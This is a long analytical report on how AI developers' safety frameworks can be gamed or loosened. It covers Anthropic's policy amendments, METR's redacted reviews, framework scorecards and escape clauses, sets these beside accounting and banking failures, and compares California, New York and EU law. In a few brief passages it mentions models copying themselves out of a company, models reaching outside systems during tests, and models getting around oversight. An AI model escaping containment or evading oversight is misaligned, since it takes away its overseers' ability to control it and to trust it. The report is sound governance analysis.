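Accounting has a well-known example of people learning to structure deals to meet a numerical threshold. In the 1990s, an American company could set up a separate legal entity for its own purposes and keep that entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity and contributed equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That equity had to be genuinely at risk. An entity with $100 million in assets therefore needed only $3 million from outside.

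Enron, an energy company, used many such entities to hide debt and inflate its profits. In 1997 one of them, called Chewco, bought a stake in an Enron partnership for $383 million, so it needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. Barclays Bank provided roughly that much under documents that let Enron call the money equity, but required $6.6 million in cash reserves as security. That left less than $5 million at risk, a little over 1% of the price. Enron kept Chewco off its books for four years. In November 2001 it admitted that Chewco had failed the test and restated its accounts, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

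The 3% figure was so low that a company could satisfy the rule while bearing nearly all of an entity's losses. Critics of thresholds usually have this weakness in mind. But in Chewco's case Enron didn't satisfy the rule, and once investigators learned about the reserves, they could show this with simple arithmetic. Arguing about whether Enron's accounts were "fair" would have taken longer. A precise number makes cheating easier to prove, but only for someone who can see all the documents. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, said the company had not told it about the reserves.

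In 2003 the American standard-setters replaced the test with a broader question about who would bear most of an entity's losses or receive most of its gains. They also kept a numerical threshold, presuming that equity below 10% of assets was too little unless the company could show otherwise. These changes made the rule harder for companies to design around.

### Marking one's own argument

A duty to make a strong argument contains no number like Enron's 3%, so a company can meet it in form by lowering its standard for what counts as strong. It can, for example, admit a weakness and carry on as before. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in several places in the August Risk Report but left its conclusions unchanged. A long list of limitations is often a sign of honesty, but it restrains a company only if some entry could have changed the decision.

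A company that has to make strong arguments about each danger its plan covers can also reduce that work by defining a danger as out of scope. Anthropic's August report dealt with autonomous AI systems, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main dangers, though he understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough. The omission looks odder given that Anthropic had kept a model from the public that spring because of its skill at cyberattacks.

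A company can also game the goals it sets for itself by choosing easy ones. Suppose one company sets ten difficult goals and meets six, while another sets ten easy ones and meets them all. The second looks more reliable, although the first may have done far more for safety. If outsiders judge companies by the share of goals met, companies will learn to set easier goals. To avoid this, outsiders would have to judge how difficult each goal was when the company set it, which takes much more knowledge of the company's work.

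A company can also conclude that its model is acceptably safe by measuring only marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what already exists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company accepts an increase of up to 10% over the existing risk, and eight companies in turn release models that each add 10%, the total risk more than doubles (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though each company truthfully said its own contribution was small. Measuring against a fixed baseline year, as OpenAI does for weapons, would reveal the increase.

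Anthropic has partly guarded against this. Its August report covered absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Its board and trust must also approve a report in which the marginal argument plays a major role. But Anthropic's executives prepare the report, so they have a large say in how prominent that argument appears.

The same executives might also avoid a required outside review by deciding that their report is not "significantly redacted". The board or the trust could decide otherwise, if it was willing to use that power. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and he thought it should at least request one next time.

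A company can also keep evidence secret without redacting it, by never putting it in a report. METR's review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, notes that the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked METR to comment. Yet much of the report's evidence was unpublished, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. If outside review depends on the amount of redaction, leaving evidence out is the easiest way to avoid review.

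### What Anthropic removed from METR's work

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times, on different terms. In a 2025 pilot, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and obtained additional unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. The table compares its four reviews of Anthropic in 2026.

| Subject of METR's review | What METR could use | What Anthropic withheld from the public |
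|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February Risk Report | The report and some unpublished evidence from other joint work | No specific redactions for METR to judge, but much of the underlying evidence |
| Misalignment, August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Nothing from METR's review |
| Automated research, August Risk Report | The private report and extensive internal data | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
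| The pace of research at Anthropic, October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The review of the misalignment section had the weakest formal protection. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions. But METR worked only from the internal report and called its review "relatively lightweight".

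The wider assessment, published in November, had stronger terms and much heavier redactions. METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether its findings depended on what was missing, so Anthropic couldn't cut evidence without readers knowing. METR also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

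The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a reviewer who spends eleven weeks with internal data has more secrets to leave out than one who sees only a report. Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment of a heavily redacted assessment by giving METR less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything else important to the report's conclusions.

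The November redactions still removed the material critics would most want to check. According to Mowshowitz, they included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might prevent research from accelerating further, so the public got METR's conclusions about each bottleneck without the reasons. METR's main public evidence was a benchmark analysis, and Brinsa notes that its result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on an assumption about how difficult the tasks were. METR thought that most versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well. Its staff had other reasons for settling on a figure near two, but readers had to take many of those on trust. METR wrote that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

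Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, and if so, the redactions protect the public as well as the company. But the same redactions would protect a company whose evidence was weak or embarrassing, and readers can't tell the two cases apart.

British MPs tried to settle the matter by asking for the full text of METR's assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter written for Anthropic on 4 December, White (2026) refused to give the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

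The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in private. This distinction seems right, because the stated danger is that competitors will learn how to go faster, and letting a few MPs read the document under strict conditions would add little to that. The MPs would probably need expert help to judge what they read.

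Anthropic can also decline to be tested at all. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In the earlier model's terms, a company that chooses its inspectors, what they see and what they may publish has considerable control over the chance of exposure. Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most companies have, but it could give them less next time.

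### Scoring the documents

Outsiders who can't inspect AI companies can at least compare their promises. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that existed in late 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

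Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion, was 54%. Governance had the widest gap between the ceiling (75%) and the median (20%).

These were mostly threshold-based frameworks, and Anthropic had not yet adopted version 3.0, so the results show how vague threshold commitments can be. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many defined their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable test for them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including a pause in development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A company can comply with such a framework by considering a pause when a model crosses a threshold and then continuing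 development.

The frameworks also rarely gave anyone inside the company a way to challenge such a decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks might be better understood as tools for companies' own learning than as ways to hold them accountable.

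The researchers' method favours specific promises because it defines good risk management as measurable triggers paired with measurable safeguards. A company that replaced its triggers with a duty to argue well would probably score lower even if its models became safer. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

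The peer ceiling illustrates that limitation. The researchers fairly present it as evidence that companies could do much better today. But a company could copy its competitors' best wording on each criterion and score three times the median without changing anything its engineers do. Comparing companies' Risk Reports, as Karnofsky proposes, would make such copying less useful.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on a wider range of practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade of the eight companies assessed, a C+. No company scored above a D for its preparations to keep much more powerful AI under control. Even the leaders fell well short in both assessments, which used different methods but both depended heavily on what the companies had chosen to make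 public.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that should have identified this kind of danger.

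Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the aircraft must be safe after more than thirty years of service, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open but gave its customer the impression that the task was finished. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

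The Nimrod safety case also had an outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's representative had approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. Critics who want an outside judge for AI companies therefore need to ask for one with the time and expertise to find mistakes, and a reason to look for them even when the customer would prefer to be finished.

AI companies can make a similar mistake by treating several years without a catastrophe as evidence that the next model will be safe too, even though their newest models have no thirty-year record. An argument written under that assumption might cover every topic Anthropic's policy lists and still contain no serious search for what could go wrong.

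Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove there was none. Karnofsky gave much the same reason for preferring Risk Reports, which don't assume that the company has met a standard. Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who would use them. Anthropic's August report is called a Risk Report and was written by its own staff, but it is long.

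## Drift: how commitments change as they begin to cost something

A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can usually amend it instead of gaming it. Some amendments are sensible, since the first frameworks date from 2023, when companies knew little about the models of 2026. But if a company loosens each requirement shortly before having to meet it, the requirements do little good, however strict they looked at first.

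### Eight amendments in three years

Anthropic has left the clearest record because it publishes a changelog with its policy. The table compares each new version with the one before it.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed | When the loosened duty would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Testing every six months instead of three; self-replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards; wider escape clause | Testing: immediately |
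| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Seven weeks later |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing significant | Protection against some kinds of insider | Eight days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; the Roadmap; sabotage as a listed danger | The pause; security against states as a duty of its own; the argument about misalignment; nuclear and radiological weapons | Within about two years, on its leaders' estimates |
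| 3.1, early April 2026 | Clearer wording on research and on freedom to pause | Nothing significant | – |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | The trust's powers over outside review | Nothing significant | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Less harm needed to cross the threshold for new weapons | The model must replace a leading specialist, not just help significantly | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a Risk Report has redactions | Fewer staff need see the full report; narrower research threshold | The next month, for the report |

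Version 2.0 followed a year in which Anthropic broke some of its own rules. On its policy page, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of others. It had also designed one set of tests without the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a model trained with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It then doubled the testing interval and dropped the sixfold margin, which it thought nobody could yet estimate reliably.

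Both changes had good reasons. Teams that test every three months have less time to improve their tests. But Anthropic responded to breaking its rules partly by relaxing them, and it concluded from the experience that it needed more flexibility as well as better tracking of compliance.

A less noticeable change concerned models that escape. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the first two versions, points out that the old policy aimed at "containment", which covered a model copying itself out of the company or being stolen. The new policy covered only security. The old ASL-3 rules had done little about escapes, but the omission looks worse after the summer of 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests.

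In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It hadn't published a definition when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic decided to drop a closely related promise, about defining the next level's tests, in March 2025, according to the changelog. It said this was because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels.

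The changes in version 3.0 were much larger, though Anthropic kept the protections it already had. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level that would trigger its promised argument about misalignment, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed the requirement. (It had already been writing voluntary reports on sabotage, which cover some of the same ground.)

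Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It split chemical and biological weapons into known and new kinds, added sabotage, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons. It also dropped its promise to keep assessing cyberattacks, which had never had a threshold. GovAI found no explanation for the removals in the policy and guessed that Anthropic now thought the dropped dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

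Anthropic's amendments mostly added thresholds that were still distant and procedures that were fairly easy to carry out, while the substantive duties they loosened were often about to apply. Self-interest could explain this, and so could honest learning, because engineers discover what is wrong with a requirement when they try to meet it. But learning should sometimes make a safeguard stricter when it is about to apply, and it's hard to find an example of that in the versions up to 3.0. Anthropic did apply ASL-3 before it was sure that it had to, so it was willing to accept burdens under the rules it kept.

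### How the escape clause grew

The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. GovAI notes that the second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

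The wider clause still applied only if the competitor's conduct posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic would therefore add little to that risk. Anthropic would also have to admit how high the overall risk was, press the US government to act, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised to meet the strictest standards unless competitors were careless. Except when it has a clear lead, it now promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful.

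If all developers knew what the others were doing, the old and new promises would free Anthropic from delaying in much the same cases. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors and each independently has a 20% chance of being careless. At least one will be careless about 67% of the time, which could have released Anthropic from the old promise. The new promise applies only in the other 33% of cases, when all five are careful.

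The two wordings differ when Anthropic doesn't know whether it has a careless competitor, which it expects to happen often. The old wording kept Anthropic bound until it could point to such a competitor, while the new one leaves it free until it can show that there isn't one.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. The careful company will lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence the industry. A promise to pause even if others continue could make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

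In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments had shown less interest in safety than it had hoped, and that its higher safety levels might be impossible to reach without their involvement. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Defining them that way would have been a worse kind of drift, because Anthropic would have seemed to be keeping its promise.

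The argument depends on its assumption about how much Anthropic influences other developers. Suppose careless developers would create 4 units of risk if Anthropic stopped, and Anthropic adds 1 unit by continuing with incomplete safeguards. Continuing reduces the total only if Anthropic's research and example cut the risk from those developers by more than 25%. If they cut it by 10%, the total is 4.6 units instead of 4, and Anthropic should have paused.

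Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, believes the company has a large influence. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a company's practice once they start losing recruits to it. As a recent example, he says that in autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever other companies did, and a White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. This suggests that one company's example can spread, at least when others give up fairly little by copying it.

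Williams and Freund argued in their GovAI article that a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed governments to act. Karnofsky doubted this, because Anthropic would probably have had to pause before it could prove that the danger was real, and people might have thought it was raising a false alarm.

He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which both sides would be better off if both held back. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. That was a reasonable judgement in February. By the autumn, agreement looked less hopeless because the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slower pace, though accepting one would be much harder.

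### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. He had been asking because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier assurance that it would not advance the state of AI.

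Mowshowitz, writing on 1 April 2026, supports this with a public exchange. Someone had complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fell behind. Hubinger now says that he was explaining what the policy's conditions were, and that he never claimed they couldn't change.

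Neither critic wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it. But he objected that people had chosen jobs, given support and withheld criticism because of the promise, so the company should face some consequence for breaking it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to, but thought the change had made future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust.

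Mowshowitz also denied that the escape clause had prepared readers for version 3.0. The new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold, whereas the old clause would only have let it follow a careless competitor.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that his own earlier writing had recommended escape clauses. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had relied on those promises. He wanted people to judge each amendment on its merits, so that it would be hard to change good policies for bad reasons without making every policy hard to change.

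Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic hadn't waited until it was about to reach a threshold before dropping the old requirements. He thought they were already distorting daily work, and that abandoning them at the last moment would have sent competitors a worse signal. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky's own statements had been reasonable, but objected to what other employees had said.

I think Karnofsky is right that the text allowed the change, but the critics are right about what Anthropic had led people to expect. Version 2.2 still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the escape clause was in a footnote. It isn't fair for a company to gain trust from its opening statement and then expect everyone to have relied on a footnote.

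Researchers at GovAI took a position between the two. They agreed that Anthropic had failed to correct a false impression and understood why some people trusted it less. They were not very worried about losing the pause commitment, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would carry it out. They worried more that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything like Risk Reports.

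Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost. The halt to general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November could become such a case, but it was only days old in early December and didn't stop development.

A simple change to the amendment procedure, requiring advance notice, would have helped. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any notice. If it had promised six months' notice before loosening a safeguard, versions 2.1 and 2.2 would have taken effect too late to apply to Claude Opus 4, and the promise to pause would have lasted until August 2026. Anthropic could still have loosened its commitments, but its critics would have had time to respond before the changes took effect.

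### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two months later, it described how it was preparing for models to reach its High threshold in biology. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

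The Frontier Model Forum sets out the clause's limits. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. The public acknowledgement is useful because it lets outsiders know when OpenAI has used the clause.

Other parts of the revision were stricter. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the greater attention to misaligned models inside the company, a topic the old version had covered in one sentence. But the critic also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't stated how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again after the Hugging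 Face breach.

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional before Anthropic did. The Forum quotes DeepMind's warning that whether it adopts its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, with much less social value if only one company follows them. It may also lower a model's security level if the model can do little more than widely available models that haven't caused severe harm.

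Version 3.0 therefore moved Anthropic closer to a position Google already held. People reacted more strongly to Anthropic, probably because it had promised more. That gives companies an unfortunate incentive to promise little. Google has also tightened its framework in places. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

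### The Roadmap's first eight months

The Roadmap replaced some of what Anthropic had given up, so the same test should apply to it. By 19 October 2026 it had contained twelve goals, counting two research projects separately. Five were still open, and the table shows what happened to the other seven.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April |
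| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Build a way to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
| Try out work under extreme security | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little on physical security |
| Uphold the constitution for Claude | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
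| Beat outside jailbreakers | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |

By my count, Anthropic met five of the seven goals, delayed one and then mostly met it, and retired one with parts unfinished. The log doesn't show whether Anthropic met the first and third on time or a few days late. Anthropic labels none of its goals "missed".

Anthropic made progress on the goal despite the delay. In May, it moved staff to more general security work and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. With a rigid deadline, Anthropic might have rushed out a report in May instead.

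The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, and to thoroughly attack its own arguments that its models were aligned. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, and it attacked the arguments less extensively than it had intended. Then, 18 days after the deadline, it retired the whole goal while it considered which alignment goals would work best.

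The Anthropic Roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since then. Three weeks later, as Zinner noted, the company declared its automated-research threshold met. The main policy still requires alignment assessments at that threshold, but the work no longer has a public deadline.

Some changes have gone in the other direction. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its largest security goal, along with two new policy goals. The log is unusually complete, and even records the correction of a mistyped date. Readers can see how the Roadmap has drifted, which they can't do with most frameworks, but they have to assess the changes themselves.

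### When the baseline moves

A commitment can also weaken without being amended if the company measures risk against a baseline that changes. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep". If a company counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose, each dangerous release makes the next look less harmful.

A company can weaken its safeguards considerably and still keep a promise to stay safer than a careless competitor. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99%, 97% and 90% of misuse attempts. If the first two may relax their safeguards as long as they remain better than the third's, both could drop to 91%. The share of attempts that get past the first company's safeguards would then rise from 1% to 9%.

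Companies differ in how exposed they are to drift. According to the Forum, Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download, and Meta asks whether a model enables something that other frontier models don't. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge whether a model was dangerous, which prevented drift at that step, but its escape clause allowed drift at the next step by letting competitors' behaviour affect how strong its safeguards had to be.

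A fixed baseline has problems too. The world becomes more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to an old standard may fall behind others that don't. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the industry's current standard and share enough information to make this possible. That would stop any one company from falling below the others, but the whole industry could still lower its standards.

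Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains a partial remedy that is still in force. It requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. The company doesn't have to stop, but a reader who compares its reports over several years could see the accepted level of risk rising.

### A threshold raised: Silicon Valley Bank

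After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of American banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that the threshold grouped them with the largest Wall Street banks, and in 2015 the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank asked for a higher one. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion.

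The bank's parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers and directors first. When one of the bank's risk measures exceeded its limit, they had changed the assumptions behind the measure instead of properly reducing the risk. The review also blamed supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and slow to make the bank fix them. When the bank failed, 31 supervisory findings were still open.

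The review blamed the looser regime after 2018, mainly for how the Federal Reserve had put it into practice. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It did not conclude that stricter rules would have saved the bank. Supervisors also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this.

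This case shows one advantage of thresholds. Congress changed a number on a known date, so reviewers could later apply the old rules to the bank's accounts and estimate what difference the change had made. But they had to interview supervisors to find out how their attitudes had changed.

### A principle applied weakly: Northern Rock

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) described its approach as "principles-based". It had eleven broad principles, including one that a firm must conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence. The FSA relied heavily on senior managers to decide what the principles required, but it also had many detailed rules.

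Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in the north-east of England, depended on borrowing from financial markets to fund its loans. In August 2007 those markets froze. In September, news that the Bank of England was giving it emergency support set off the first run on a British bank in more than a century, and the government nationalised it the following February.

In January 2008 a parliamentary committee named the bank's directors as the main cause, but it also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. In March the FSA's internal auditors reported too little contact with the bank, too few staff and poor oversight by managers. Supervisors had allowed three years between full assessments, the longest period available, and had given the bank no programme for reducing its risks. The FSA acknowledged that its supervision had been unacceptable but thought it impossible to judge whether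 better work would have changed the outcome.

The auditors blamed the way the FSA had applied its framework, not the use of principles as such. A broader review in 2009 by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, went further and criticised a philosophy of placing too much trust in markets and senior managers. Detailed rules hadn't protected the bank either. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's use of a new method for calculating capital, which allowed it to hold less, and the bank then announced a higher dividend.

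The drift at Northern Rock was harder to see than the change in American law. The FSA didn't have to rewrite a principle to visit the bank less often, and the public learned only after the run how little supervision there had been. Anthropic's duty to make a strong argument could weaken in the same way. The August Anthropic Risk Report lists changes to the policy's wording since the previous report, but such a list wouldn't show whether the company had accepted an argument in 2028 that it would have rejected in 2026.

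## How laws combine thresholds and principles

A company that writes its own safety framework can also loosen it. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that slightly limits this freedom. GovAI notes that all three laws build on frameworks that companies had already published. Each law uses a fixed threshold, based mainly on the computing power used in training, to determine which developers must comply. It then gives those developers broader duties to manage risk.

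The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's closely related *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most developers show compliance with the EU AI Act through the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
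|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
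| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company, which must justify them |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Code signatories promise to; others must meet the Act's duties another way |
| How it may amend the framework | Publishes changes and reasons within 30 days | The same | Keeps it "state of the art", logs changes, and sends the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
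| Who can inspect | Nobody has a general power to test models | The same, but a new state office can require more reporting | The AI Office can demand information and access to models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |

### Why the laws count computing power

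A developer can work out whether it will cross a computing threshold before it starts training. For example, 20,000 chips each performing 500 trillion useful operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American one in about 116. This calculation doesn't require anyone to agree on what the model can do, a question that has caused much trouble for Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

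California also made its thresholds fairly hard to evade. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the revenue total includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't stay below the thresholds by splitting up its training or its business. It could stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, but the model would be somewhat less capable, and the duties avoided consist mostly of writing and reporting.

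Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds over time. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold each year, as Anthropic estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. California's law would no longer cover a new model with that ability, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

The Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, and both criteria favour thresholds based on computing power over those based on capability.

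An earlier version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. An analysis for the California Assembly lists removing that power among several changes made to "address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### What the broader duties require

California law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. But it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an event or specify what safeguards the company needs. The company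 decides both, and the state can penalise it for not following its published framework.

New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, which should make it harder to comply by making only a few general remarks. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement it, and companies may dislike vague duties that a regulator will interpret. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

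The European Code combines the two designs more fully. Each signatory must divide every major risk into tiers, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. These requirements are much like if-then commitments, with a useful forecast added. But each signatory's framework must also ensure that risks are "acceptable" at all times, and its methods will often have to be at least as good as the state of the art. The Code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which should make it harder for a company to follow the wording while defeating the aim, much as anti-abuse provisions do in tax law.

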